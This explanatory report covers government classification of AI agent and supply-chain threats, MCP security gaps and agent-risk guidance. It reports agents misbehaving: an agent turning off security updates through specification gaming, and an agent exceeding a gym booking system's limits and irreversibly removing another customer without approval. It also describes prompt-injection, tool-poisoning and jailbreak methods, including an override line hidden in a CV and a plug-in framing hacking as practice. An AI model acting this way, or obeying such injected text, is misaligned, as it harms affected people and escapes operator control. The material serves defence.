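# How governments classify threats to AI agents and software supply chains, and what follows from an official category

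## What an official threat category is and who issues one

An official threat category is a named class of threat that a government body defines, adopts or cites in a published document. Examples include prompt injection and the "agentic offensive framework", the name US agencies give to software that lets attackers run intrusions with AI agents. Security agencies publish these categories so that the people who build, buy and defend software can use the same terms.

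Official threat categories differ in whether they bind a company and in what they classify. A category may appear in a bulletin that the company can ignore, in a contract it has signed, or in law. It may classify a coding mistake, a method of attack, an event, or a company.

### Agents, tools, suppliers and injected text

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human intervention. For example, a purchasing agent might read a vendor's email, check the contract and approve the payment, whereas a chatbot might only draft a reply. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent as one or more generative AI models plus the surrounding software, known as "scaffolding", that lets a model use tools.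 *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST issued in October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives almost the same definition but uses the term "SI agent", for "super intelligence". Despite the name, the definition does not require a more capable system. A search of recent US documents for "AI agent" alone will therefore miss some that cover the same systems.

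A tool connection is the link through which an agent calls outside software or data. Many products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, popularised in late 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) explains it using the example of a travel assistant. A user asks for an international trip in a few words. The model works out what the request requires, a client library turns each requirement into an MCP message, and a server passes the message to the right tool, which might look up visa rules or flights and send the result back. NSA also warns that in many such set-ups, once a user has approved a server, its operator can often change what it does or what data it reads without asking again.

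The software supply chain is all the outside code, models, data and services that a product depends on, together with the parties that provide them. An attack through this supply chain in September 2025 hit users of a small email tool called postmark-mcp. According to Postmark, the email company whose name the tool used, an impostor published it on npm, a public library of software packages, built trust over 15 versions, and then in version 1.0.16 added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The impostor later deleted the package from npm, but the researcher Idan Dardikman told Infosecurity Magazine (*Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*) that this did not protect people who had already installed it. Dardikman thought the added code might have affected 300 organisations. That number is a rough guess and doesn't match the article's own figures, since a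 fifth of 15,000 downloaders would be 3,000.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can fix SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully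 fix prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

### Four things that governments classify

Governments label types of flaw, attackers' techniques, incidents and suppliers. A label on one of these implies nothing about the other three, even when the same news story covers all four.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the usual catalogue of types of flaw, which are recurring mistakes in design or code. A CVE record is the public numbered entry for one specific vulnerability in one or more products. NSA files the danger that an MCP system will run an attacker's code under four CWE types, and it also cites CVE-2025-49596, a single bug in a program for testing MCP servers, which version 0.14.1 fixed. A threat can have a CWE type without a CVE record. *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), from the security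 company Snyk, lists the email tool under CWE-506 but gives no CVE, so a firm that checked its software only against CVE records would have missed it. The public database OSV gave the tool its own number in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A new official category for attackers' tools does not necessarily involve new techniques. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five such frameworks and reports numerous incidents involving them at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. It adds that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target, so defenders have no new type of flaw to look for.

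An incident is an event, and here the definitions need close reading. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. In a footnote they treat actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection, or from a deliberately backdoored model, as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. NIST had in January sorted the novel security risks of agents into three groups:

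- attacks through training data or input, such as prompt injection
- backdoors that someone plants in a model on purpose
- harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has compromised.

Only the last fits the October definition. If a hidden instruction tricks an agent into handing over customer records, the operator has a cybersecurity incident but not, by this definition, a control incident. If the agent makes unauthorised payments with no attacker involved, the operator may have a control incident. The three agencies say that cybersecurity incidents and control incidents are "not coextensive".

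An incident also does not imply a defect in a product. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a February 2026 attack by a low-skilled person who used commercial AI services and stolen credentials. The attacker got in through weak passwords and missing multi-factor authentication.

Of the four labels, the one applied to a supplier differs most from the others. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after negotiations over how the military could use Claude failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026); one court upheld the designation in September 2026, after another had found a separate designation unlawful. A buyer cannot infer from a designation that the product contains a catalogued flaw, and a supplier can be designated even if its products have no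 catalogued flaws.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the instruments by how strongly they bind a private supplier. KEV is the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and ETSI is a European standards body.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A security agency | Nobody | No penalty; the exposure remains |
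| Guidance | One or more security agencies | Nobody | No penalty from the issuer |
| Catalogue entry | The operator of the catalogue: MITRE for CWE and ATLAS, CISA for KEV | Nobody by itself | Nothing, unless a directive, contract or law refers to the entry |
| Technical standard | NIST, ETSI and similar bodies | Whoever must meet it under a law or contract | A breach of that law or contract |
| Binding directive | CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Civilian federal agencies | Follow-up by CISA; the sanctions have been weak |
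| Contract clause | The buyer | The supplier that signs | Withheld payment, termination or a claim for damages |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | The penalties that the statute sets |
| Designation | An official with a statutory power | Government buyers and, in some cases, their contractors | A contractor risks its government work |

The same text can be advice for one reader and an order for another. In its alert on agentic offensive frameworks, CISA "urges" organisations to act and supplies the information "as is". It advises them to prioritise repairs using the method in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. That method is optional for a private hospital but compulsory for the Treasury Department, because CISA (2026) issued the directive in June as an order to federal agencies, with deadlines for repairs. The directive also gives KEV entries their force. Listing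 a vulnerability does not itself order anyone to act, but the directive makes KEV status one of the factors that set an agency's priorities.

The U.S. Code defines a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency". The director of the White House budget office may revise or repeal a directive that departs from the office's security policies. CISA notes that directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain Defense Department and intelligence community systems.

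An earlier compulsory directive, from 2021, required agencies to fix KEV vulnerabilities by set dates and report their progress, but it did not penalise those that missed the dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that the Department of Homeland Security did not consistently check agencies' reports of their own compliance, though the department may have improved since.

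A contract clause ranks above a government directive for suppliers because the directive binds the agency and not the companies that sell to it. CISA only encourages everyone else to follow suit. Its acting director, Nick Anderson, "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions", according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A supplier acquires a duty when the agency writes the repair deadlines into the contract, and the agency then has remedies that CISA lacks.

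Technical standards also become binding only when a customer or a law requires them. David C organized the NCSC's advice on prompt injection around an ETSI standard for the security of AI systems, and developers can disregard both until the standard is required. An auditor can then check each of its requirements.

### The issuing bodies and their powers

- CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, warns and advises anyone, keeps the KEV catalogue, and can give orders only to civilian federal agencies.
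- NSA issues security specifications and countermeasures for national security systems, the Department of War and the defence industry; others may use its papers by choice.
- NIST writes standards, guidelines and definitions, and has no power to punish a company that disregards them.
- The UK's NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical advice and helps with serious incidents, while separate regulators enforce the law.
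- The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advises through its Australian Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with five agencies from four other countries.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports member states and prepares certification schemes, but cannot fine a company.
- The European Commission proposes EU laws, adopts detailed rules under them, and enforces some of them itself, including the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

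No single body on this list can name a threat, require every affected company to address it, and punish those that refuse. A supplier that sells in several places has to consult several sources to work out what it must do, and experts GAO consulted named fragmented regulation as a key challenge.

### The running case

A firm sells an invoicing agent to customers in the EU and to a civilian US federal agency. The agent works with customer records and relies on a tool from another company. An altered update to that tool goes out, and someone uses it to read those records. The firm learns of this on Monday at 09:00.

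The case resembles postmark-mcp, except that postmark-mcp was an impostor's package from its first version, while the firm chose a working tool from a real supplier. At 09:00 the firm does not know who altered the update. It may have been an intruder who broke into the toolmaker's systems, or someone at the toolmaker. The firm also does not know how the records got out. The altered tool may have copied them itself, as postmark-mcp did with emails, or it may have returned text that made the agent hand them over, which would be prompt injection.

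EU law applies to the firm's sales in the EU. Its duties to the American customer depend largely on their contract, since CISA's directive binds the customer agency and not the firm. The toolmaker may have obligations to the firm under a separate contract, or none if the firm took the tool from a public library on standard terms. Several reporting deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of an incident.

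## Reading government guidance on AI agents

Someone who runs an AI agent and wants government advice will probably start with the joint guidance that six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued on 1 May 2026. It is about 30 pages long and consists mostly of lists of recommended practices, which few organisations could adopt all at once. It helps to find out what the document covers, whom each part addresses, how it groups the risks and what it disclaims before reading the lists. The reader can then pick out the practices that would change something in their own organisation.

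### Scope, audience and disclaimer

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write mainly about agents built on large language models, covering attacks on agents, weaknesses in agents, and harm from an agent's own behaviour. They say little about criminals who use agents to attack other people. A hospital worried about such attacks needs a different document, such as the Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), which describes attackers who use AI to develop exploits within hours and target many victims at once.

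The agencies address their introduction to governments, critical infrastructure and industry, which covers nearly every reader. The short notes at the head of each set of practices are more useful because they are specific. The practices for designing agents are for developers, those for training and testing them are for developers and vendors, and those for deployment and operation are for vendors and operators. An accounts department that buys a finished agent can therefore start with deployment, about two-thirds of the way through, and use the earlier parts to prepare questions for the seller. The firm in the running case both builds and sells its invoicing agent, so it has to read every set.

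In a closing disclaimer, the agencies state that the material is general and not legal advice, and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Elsewhere they write that organisations "must" anticipate what could go wrong, and they call monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", but this stronger wording does not make the guidance binding. Depending on liability law, a court might still hold a company's failure to follow the guidance against the company.

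### How each category of risk works

The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behavioural, structural and accountability risks. The categories describe how harm happens, not who causes it, and one event can fall under several.

Privilege risk means that an agent has more access than its task requires, so anyone who gains control of the agent gains that access too. The agencies illustrate it with a purchasing agent:

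1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust it without checking.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and so acquires the agent's access.
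4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.
5. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the logs look normal and nobody receives an alert.

The agencies call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a trusted party with wide powers carries out the wishes of someone with few powers. The tool in the scenario was low-risk, so a company that vetted its tools one at a time would probably have approved it. The danger came from the agent's access. The company could have limited the damage by letting the agent prepare payments but not approve them.

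The same category covers stolen identities. Agents prove their identity with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal when organisations share one key among several agents or never change it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online login, told NIST that the most pressing threat to agents is people sharing their own passwords and keys with them. The logs then show only the person, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

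Design and configuration risks come from decisions that people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old approval, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from others, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. This example resembles the one about the purchasing agent, but the main remedies here are to recheck permissions at every request and keep the agents apart.

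Behaviour risks arise when an agent does harm with access it is supposed to have. An agent told to maximise a system's running time might turn off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means that the agent achieves the literal goal but defeats its purpose. They also count manipulation as a behaviour risk. In their scenario, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group.

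Prompt injection is also listed under behaviour, so a reader can't tell from the label "behaviour risk" whether an incident involved an attacker. This matters for reporting because NIST, NSA and CISA count only uninstructed actions as control incidents in their voluntary practices for rogue agents.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. The agencies describe a group of agents that plan, search and act for one another. A small flaw makes them replan the same work repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fail and produce false output, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious tool, which sends instructions back into the system, takes over a second agent and reaches sensitive data. No single bug explains the result. The agencies add that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and more often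 choose tools with persuasive ones. An attacker can therefore attract agents by describing a tool persuasively.

Accountability risks make it hard to find out what happened. If several agents help approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, the organisation may have fragmented logs and no way to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Rerunning the task may not reveal the cause, because the same prompt can produce different actions. The agencies also put models' factual mistakes under this heading, though they fit less well there.

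### Where third-party tools fit

The agencies discuss supply-chain risk under two of their five categories, not as a category of its own. Under design and configuration, they warn about unvetted third-party components with excessive access. Under structural risks, they describe attackers who publish malicious tools under legitimate or similar names, as the postmark-mcp impostor did, and tools that load new, untrusted code while running. The recommended practices for third-party components appear separately, among those for developers and vendors.

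A reader who searches the headings for "supply chain" will therefore miss most of the relevant advice. It is easier to start from a specific event and ask what each category would add. The table does this for the altered tool update in the running case, using practices the agencies recommend.

| Category | What might have gone wrong | What the firm could do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent could read every customer's records, so the tool could reach them all | Give the agent only the records that each invoice needs |
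| Design and configuration | The firm approved the tool once and accepted every later update | Allow only listed tools and versions, and verify them regularly |
| Behaviour | The tool returned text that made the agent hand over records | Check what tools return, and have a person approve transfers out of the network |
| Structural | Other agents trusted the affected agent and passed on more data | Isolate agents from one another |
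| Accountability | The logs show only requests that look normal | Record each tool call and its result, where the agent cannot alter the record |

One reason to start with the last row is that it determines how soon the firm can find out which of these happened. The agencies also refer buyers to CISA's advice on software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components. Such a list would show that the firm used the tool but not what the agent allowed it to do.

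The agencies recommend outside lists of attacks for threat modelling: MITRE ATLAS and those published by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit security group. These lists are best treated as a minimum, because the agencies write later in the same document that ATLAS and one of OWASP's lists focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

### Only low-risk tasks?

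The strictest advice in the joint guidance is one sentence in the introduction: "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." But according to the start of the same introduction, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities, which few people would call low-risk uses. Either many organisations were already acting against the advice when it was published, or the agencies did not mean it literally.

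Much of the document supports the looser reading. The agencies recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when they are needed. Neither precaution would be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies also suggest widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". CISA (2026), announcing the guidance in May, advised against broad or unrestricted access but left out the sentence about low-risk tasks.

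However, the July statement came from one agency, and the six have not withdrawn the sentence. It remains in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which was issued three days before the Australian statement and modified in September. There is also a case for caution on the merits. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, which analyzes the responses to NIST's January request, Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability and contrasted this with today's agents.

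The most workable reading is that low-risk use is the default and anything else needs a reason. The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. An organisation can apply those criteria, then write down why it allowed anything beyond low-risk use and which controls it added. The invoicing firm needs to document this because its agent handles customer records.

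The two editions differ slightly in wording. Australia's agency recommends adopting agents "with security in mind", while Canada's recommends adopting them "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use. Both agencies rule out broad or unrestricted access, although the Canadian phrase sounds stricter. Under the Australian definition, an agent relies on "an AI model, such as an LLM" (large language model), while under the Canadian definition it relies on an LLM. A supplier whose agent uses another kind of model could argue that only the Australian definition covers it, though both editions focus mainly on language models. A buyer who cites the guidance in a contract should therefore name the edition and its date.

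### The gym-booking incident

Australia's agency had an early chance to apply the categories to a real event. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system. The user had asked it to book a class. The Australian incident-response group AUSCERT reports in its *Week in review* (2026) that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude through a platform called OpenClaw, and that it found a way to reserve places weeks earlier than the system was designed to allow. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse.

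The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) filed the incident under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", a heading within the behaviour category, and used it to explain specification gaming. AUSCERT said the incident is believed to be Australia's first known autonomous AI-powered cyber attack. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, attributes the harm to both use and misuse of the AI system. The entry includes an AI-generated summary and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it carries less weight than the Directorate's account.

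The labels differ because the user and the gym need to know different things. The user needs to know why the agent acted as it did, which the agency's label explains. The gym mainly needs to know that someone else's software exploited a flaw in its booking system, and "attack" describes that well enough even though nobody intended one. The agency advised users to review and approve what their agents do. It also advised businesses to scan their software for vulnerabilities and referred them to its guidance on attacks that use AI.

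The incident also shows a weakness in the advice to stick to low-risk tasks, which the agency repeated to individuals in the same notice. Few tasks are lower-risk or less sensitive than booking a gym class, but the agent caused harm through what it could access and do while carrying out the task. Someone following only that advice would have gone ahead, but approving each change before the agent made it could have stopped the removal.

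According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the incident definitions in US federal law and NIST's own incident-response guide also do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, nobody broke into the gym user's agent, and its owner was entitled to run it.

### What NIST asked and what it heard

Those comments responded to a public request that NIST published on 8 January 2026, four months before the joint guidance. NIST asked what threats are unique to agents, which defences work, how to assess a particular agent, how to limit and monitor the places where agents operate, and what government should do next. It also asked how widely developers and users had adopted existing guidelines and what hindered adoption. NIST confined the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the misuse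 of agents for cyberattacks.

NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* states that the responses would inform voluntary guidelines, so the request was not a step towards a binding rule. The comment period closed on 9 March.

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance on implementation, help organisations share information, and promote standards. The respondents chose to reply, and many of them build or sell AI, so their views are good evidence of what industry wants from government but weak evidence of how often agents cause harm.

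Individual responses show more clearly what "novel" means. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that many of the questions are old, such as how to secure inputs, monitor actions and control access. The new problem, it said, is that an agent interprets its input and selects its own actions, so an organisation has to trust the agent's judgement as well as its code. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA, a software trade group, said that fixed rules are hard to enforce because agents switch between tools, and that attackers could exploit the information agents retain over time. Other respondents asked for shared resources. Google proposed security benchmarks designed for agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted an AI counterpart to CVE records and an extension of MITRE ATLAS.

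NIST has since begun to supply some of the common vocabulary. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with matching defences and a separate index of attacks on agentic systems. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December, so an organisation that adopts its terms now should expect some to change.

### Attacks that use agents

Later in the year, government agencies warned about the misuse that NIST had set aside in January. On 30 November, CISA issued its alert on agentic offensive frameworks, with contributions from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

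Most of CISA's advice would suit any attack, because the frameworks make familiar techniques faster and do not add new ones. CISA tells organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, patch quickly, adopt login methods that resist phishing, and divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely. To deal with automation in particular, it advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, since a framework may contact outside services during an attack. For the same reason, it advises them to decide who may take containment measures, and to test those measures, before an attack happens.

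The FBI launched a campaign called Countershift on the same day. All 55 of its field offices are taking part until 1 March, and any organisation can join (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). Officials described it to Axios as a "whole-of-government effort" (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*). The FBI names six changes in how attackers work and recommends one action for each. It advises organisations to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and which protections can take effect automatically. It also advises them to know what each machine password or access key can reach and how to shut it off, to check software updates before installing them, and to be ready to remove a harmful update quickly.

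That last piece of advice fits the invoicing firm exactly, although nothing in the running case suggests that the attacker used an agent. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, reports that the other themes are impersonation, outages that disable recovery systems, and the risks of connecting AI tools to sensitive systems. Connecting an AI tool to sensitive systems creates a threat to the organisation's own agents, so Countershift mixes two subjects that the Australian agency covers in separate documents. Readers have to work out which problem each of the six actions addresses.

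Countershift is voluntary, and so is the reporting that the FBI requests from victims. In *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the recommendations solid but said that "usually very little comes from" such campaigns. He hoped the FBI's involvement would attract more attention than usual, and wanted funding for towns and cities that cannot afford to follow the advice. His criticism is plausible, since a town without security staff can do little with the recommendations.

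### Warnings from Switzerland, Italy and Germany

Governments outside the five countries issued similar warnings in late November. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) compares the warnings, which differ in what they offer defenders.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed its first cases of an AI agent helping to carry out an intrusion. The intrusions affected companies and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. For a Swiss company, this is evidence that the threat has reached Switzerland.

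Italy's cybersecurity agency described an attack method in enough detail for a security team to test its own monitoring against it. The attackers used a framework called DeepSeek Harness with a plug-in whose built-in instructions present hacking tasks as practice exercises, which gets around the model's safety rules. One agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while five others gathered information, mapped targets, found weaknesses, broke in and kept access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours, used breached machines to reach others not directly connected to the internet, and sometimes wrote malicious code on the spot to avoid detection.

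Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, said the country may have to prepare for an avalanche of such attacks if they become available "at bargain prices". This conditional forecast gives a defender less to act on than the Italian account, though it may help a security manager argue for a budget.

All three warnings are about attackers who use agents. Organisations in these countries can also use the joint guidance to secure their own agents. Its reading list includes a European standard on AI security and a G7 paper on software bills of materials for AI.

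### What a new name adds

If the techniques are old, it is fair to ask why governments needed the term "agentic offensive framework". The UK's agency titled its alert on the subject "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", and GAO concluded in November that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. A sceptic could say that companies with good basic security have nothing new to learn and that a new term won't help the others.

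One reply is that speed alone can make a response plan obsolete. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said that attackers using the framework ARTEX had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Otto points out that the FBI did not say how common this was. Even so, a company cannot respond to such an attack in time if its plan requires a meeting before anyone may disconnect a server.

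The name may also help defenders recognise an attack. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) says that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed, and an attack that tries many routes at once leaves more traces than a patient intruder does. CISA's advice to look for bursts of activity depends on this. Defenders may lose this advantage if attackers learn to slow the frameworks down.

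Italy's agency found that the frameworks extend the reach of less experienced attackers beyond what traditional hacking usually allowed. Attackers may now use agents to target small companies that experts would not have spent time on. Skill still matters for now. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are looking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run the tools. Gray expects the larger change to come if someone sells the frameworks as a hosted service. The frameworks do not attract only beginners, however. Constantin reports that Microsoft has found state-backed groups from China and North Korea using ARTEX.

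A shared name should also let people count incidents and see whether they are increasing, but so far the public cannot do so. CISA reported "numerous" incidents, but its spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies they had affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

The sceptic is therefore mostly right about prevention, since a company that already patches quickly and keeps few systems exposed does not need a new product just because CISA has adopted a new term. But the sceptic is mostly wrong about response, and the company should still check whether anyone on duty overnight has the authority to take a server offline.

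## Checking tool connections and software components against official guidance

The person on duty at night can't reliably take the right server offline without knowing which outside tools the company's agents use and what each tool can reach. NSA's information sheet on MCP explains what to check in the connections to these tools. Governments have also published minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's software components, and for an AI version. These documents are all voluntary, but EU law separately requires an SBOM for some products.

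### How a request travels through MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the user works with an application called the host, which contains or calls the model. For each server it connects to, the host creates a connector called a client, which communicates only with that server. The server provides the tools and may run on the user's own machine or on another company's. The protocol's maintainers describe a design in which the host obtains the user's consent and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the information it needs.

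Suppose the invoicing agent in the running case uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a clerk asks it to check a supplier's invoice. At every step of the exchange, somebody takes something on trust. The messages below follow the order given in *Tools* (2025), a page of the MCP specification.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The firm trusts that the description is honest.
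2. The host passes the clerk's request to the model along with the descriptions, and the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The firm trusts that nothing the model has read, including the descriptions, has misled it.
3. The client turns the model's choice into an MCP message and sends it to the server. The firm trusts that the host has asked for any approval it needs and that the message reaches the right server.
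4. The server runs the tool. The toolmaker trusts that the request really comes from the firm and that the inputs are safe.
5. The result returns through the server and the client to the model. The firm trusts that the result is only data, though a model may follow instructions hidden in it.
6. The model answers the clerk or calls another tool. The clerk trusts the answer, and so does any other agent that uses it.

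The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not strictly require the user approval in step 3. The specification's overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the specification gives words like "must" their formal meaning only in capitals, and this one is in lower case. The page about tools says that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and the capitalized "SHOULD" makes this a formal recommendation, not a requirement. A product can therefore support MCP without asking anyone before it acts, so a buyer has to check whether it asks.

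### Eight gaps in NSA's information sheet

In a sheet released on 20 May, NSA (2026) argues that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and describes eight gaps. It lists its recommendations separately from the gaps, so the table matches each gap with the recommendations that fit it best.

| Gap | Possible consequence | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Access control: logins are optional, and many products have no user roles | Nobody can trace who reached which data, and data may leak between servers | Group tools by the sensitivity of their data, and restrict the sensitive groups |
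| Data serialisation (packing data into messages): developers decide how strictly to check the contents | Data may carry hidden code or prompts | Check every input against a fixed format, range and size |
| Approval workflows: a trusted server can often change without new consent | A harmless tool may later read sensitive data without review | Be cautious about tools that agents discover by themselves, unless something verifies their origin |
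| Tokens and sessions: the protocol does not require access tokens to expire | A thief can reuse a token and pose as a legitimate client | Sign sensitive messages, and give them expiry times and protection against replay |
| Misconfiguration: developers can deploy servers quickly without understanding the risks | A server built for weather data may end up handling private data | Isolate each tool, deny access it does not need, and scan the network for unauthorised servers |
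| Inconsistent behaviour: products interpret the same context differently | An attacker can prepare the context so that an agent reaches an unsafe result | Treat every output as untrusted input to the next step |
| Logging: developers decide what to record, and many record little | Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident | Log every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved |
| Denial of service: servers may accept floods of requests or endlessly repeating tasks | The system slows or stops, and the cause looks like heavy use | Limit the rate and size of requests and the resources each tool can use |

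The approval gap has the weakest control. NSA's sheet clearly describes the problem of tools changing after they are approved, but none of its nine recommendations calls for new approval when a tool changes.

The sheet also cites the November 2025 version of the protocol. On 28 July the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers released a newer version that removes sessions, so systems that use it have no protocol session for an attacker to hijack. A server that needs to remember something between requests issues a handle instead, such as a shopping cart number. Attackers can steal or guess these handles, so Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity and recommends tying each one to a verified user.

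The revision narrows some other gaps. Clients must now check which login service issued an authorisation code before they use it. Each web request also carries the tool's name in its header, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message. But the maintainers have deprecated the protocol's built-in Logging feature, so companies that relied on it need to record tool calls by other means. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months. An auditor who uses NSA's sheet should first ask which version of MCP each product supports.

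### What went wrong in NSA's examples

The NSA gives six examples of risks that people have identified or exploited in real systems. It doesn't consistently separate criminal attacks from researchers' demonstrations, and it gives no figures for how common either is. The examples are good evidence that the gaps matter but little evidence of how likely an attack is.

Two of the six involve running an attacker's commands. In some open-source agents, tools executed the contents of malformed messages without checking them, which exposed sensitive data on the server. MCP Inspector, the program for testing servers, also accepted unverified input, so an attacker could run code remotely by sending crafted messages. NSA gives a CVE number only for this second flaw, CVE-2025-49596.

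In another example, attackers targeted systems that look up a tool by its name in public registries or among local files. They exploited clashes between similar names to make these systems load the attackers' code instead of the real tool.

Users of the GitHub server gave the MCP tools blanket permission to act for them in both public and private "repositories", where GitHub stores software projects. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one without the user noticing. NSA also describes agents whose output contained hidden instructions, which the next agent in the chain could treat as a prompt.

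The WhatsApp example is the most useful for judging tool approvals. Researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing WhatsApp messages without notifying the user. The malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, so a reviewer who read the description at installation would have found nothing wrong.

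### How an approved tool can change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows such a switch because approval and updates are separate. Under the November specification, a server whose list of tools changes SHOULD notify the client. The client then requests the new list, and the specification includes no step at which anyone approves it. A tool's definition contains a name, a description and the expected inputs, but no field for a version number or a hash. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or text, which changes if anyone alters the original.) The host therefore has to keep its own copy of the definition to detect a change.

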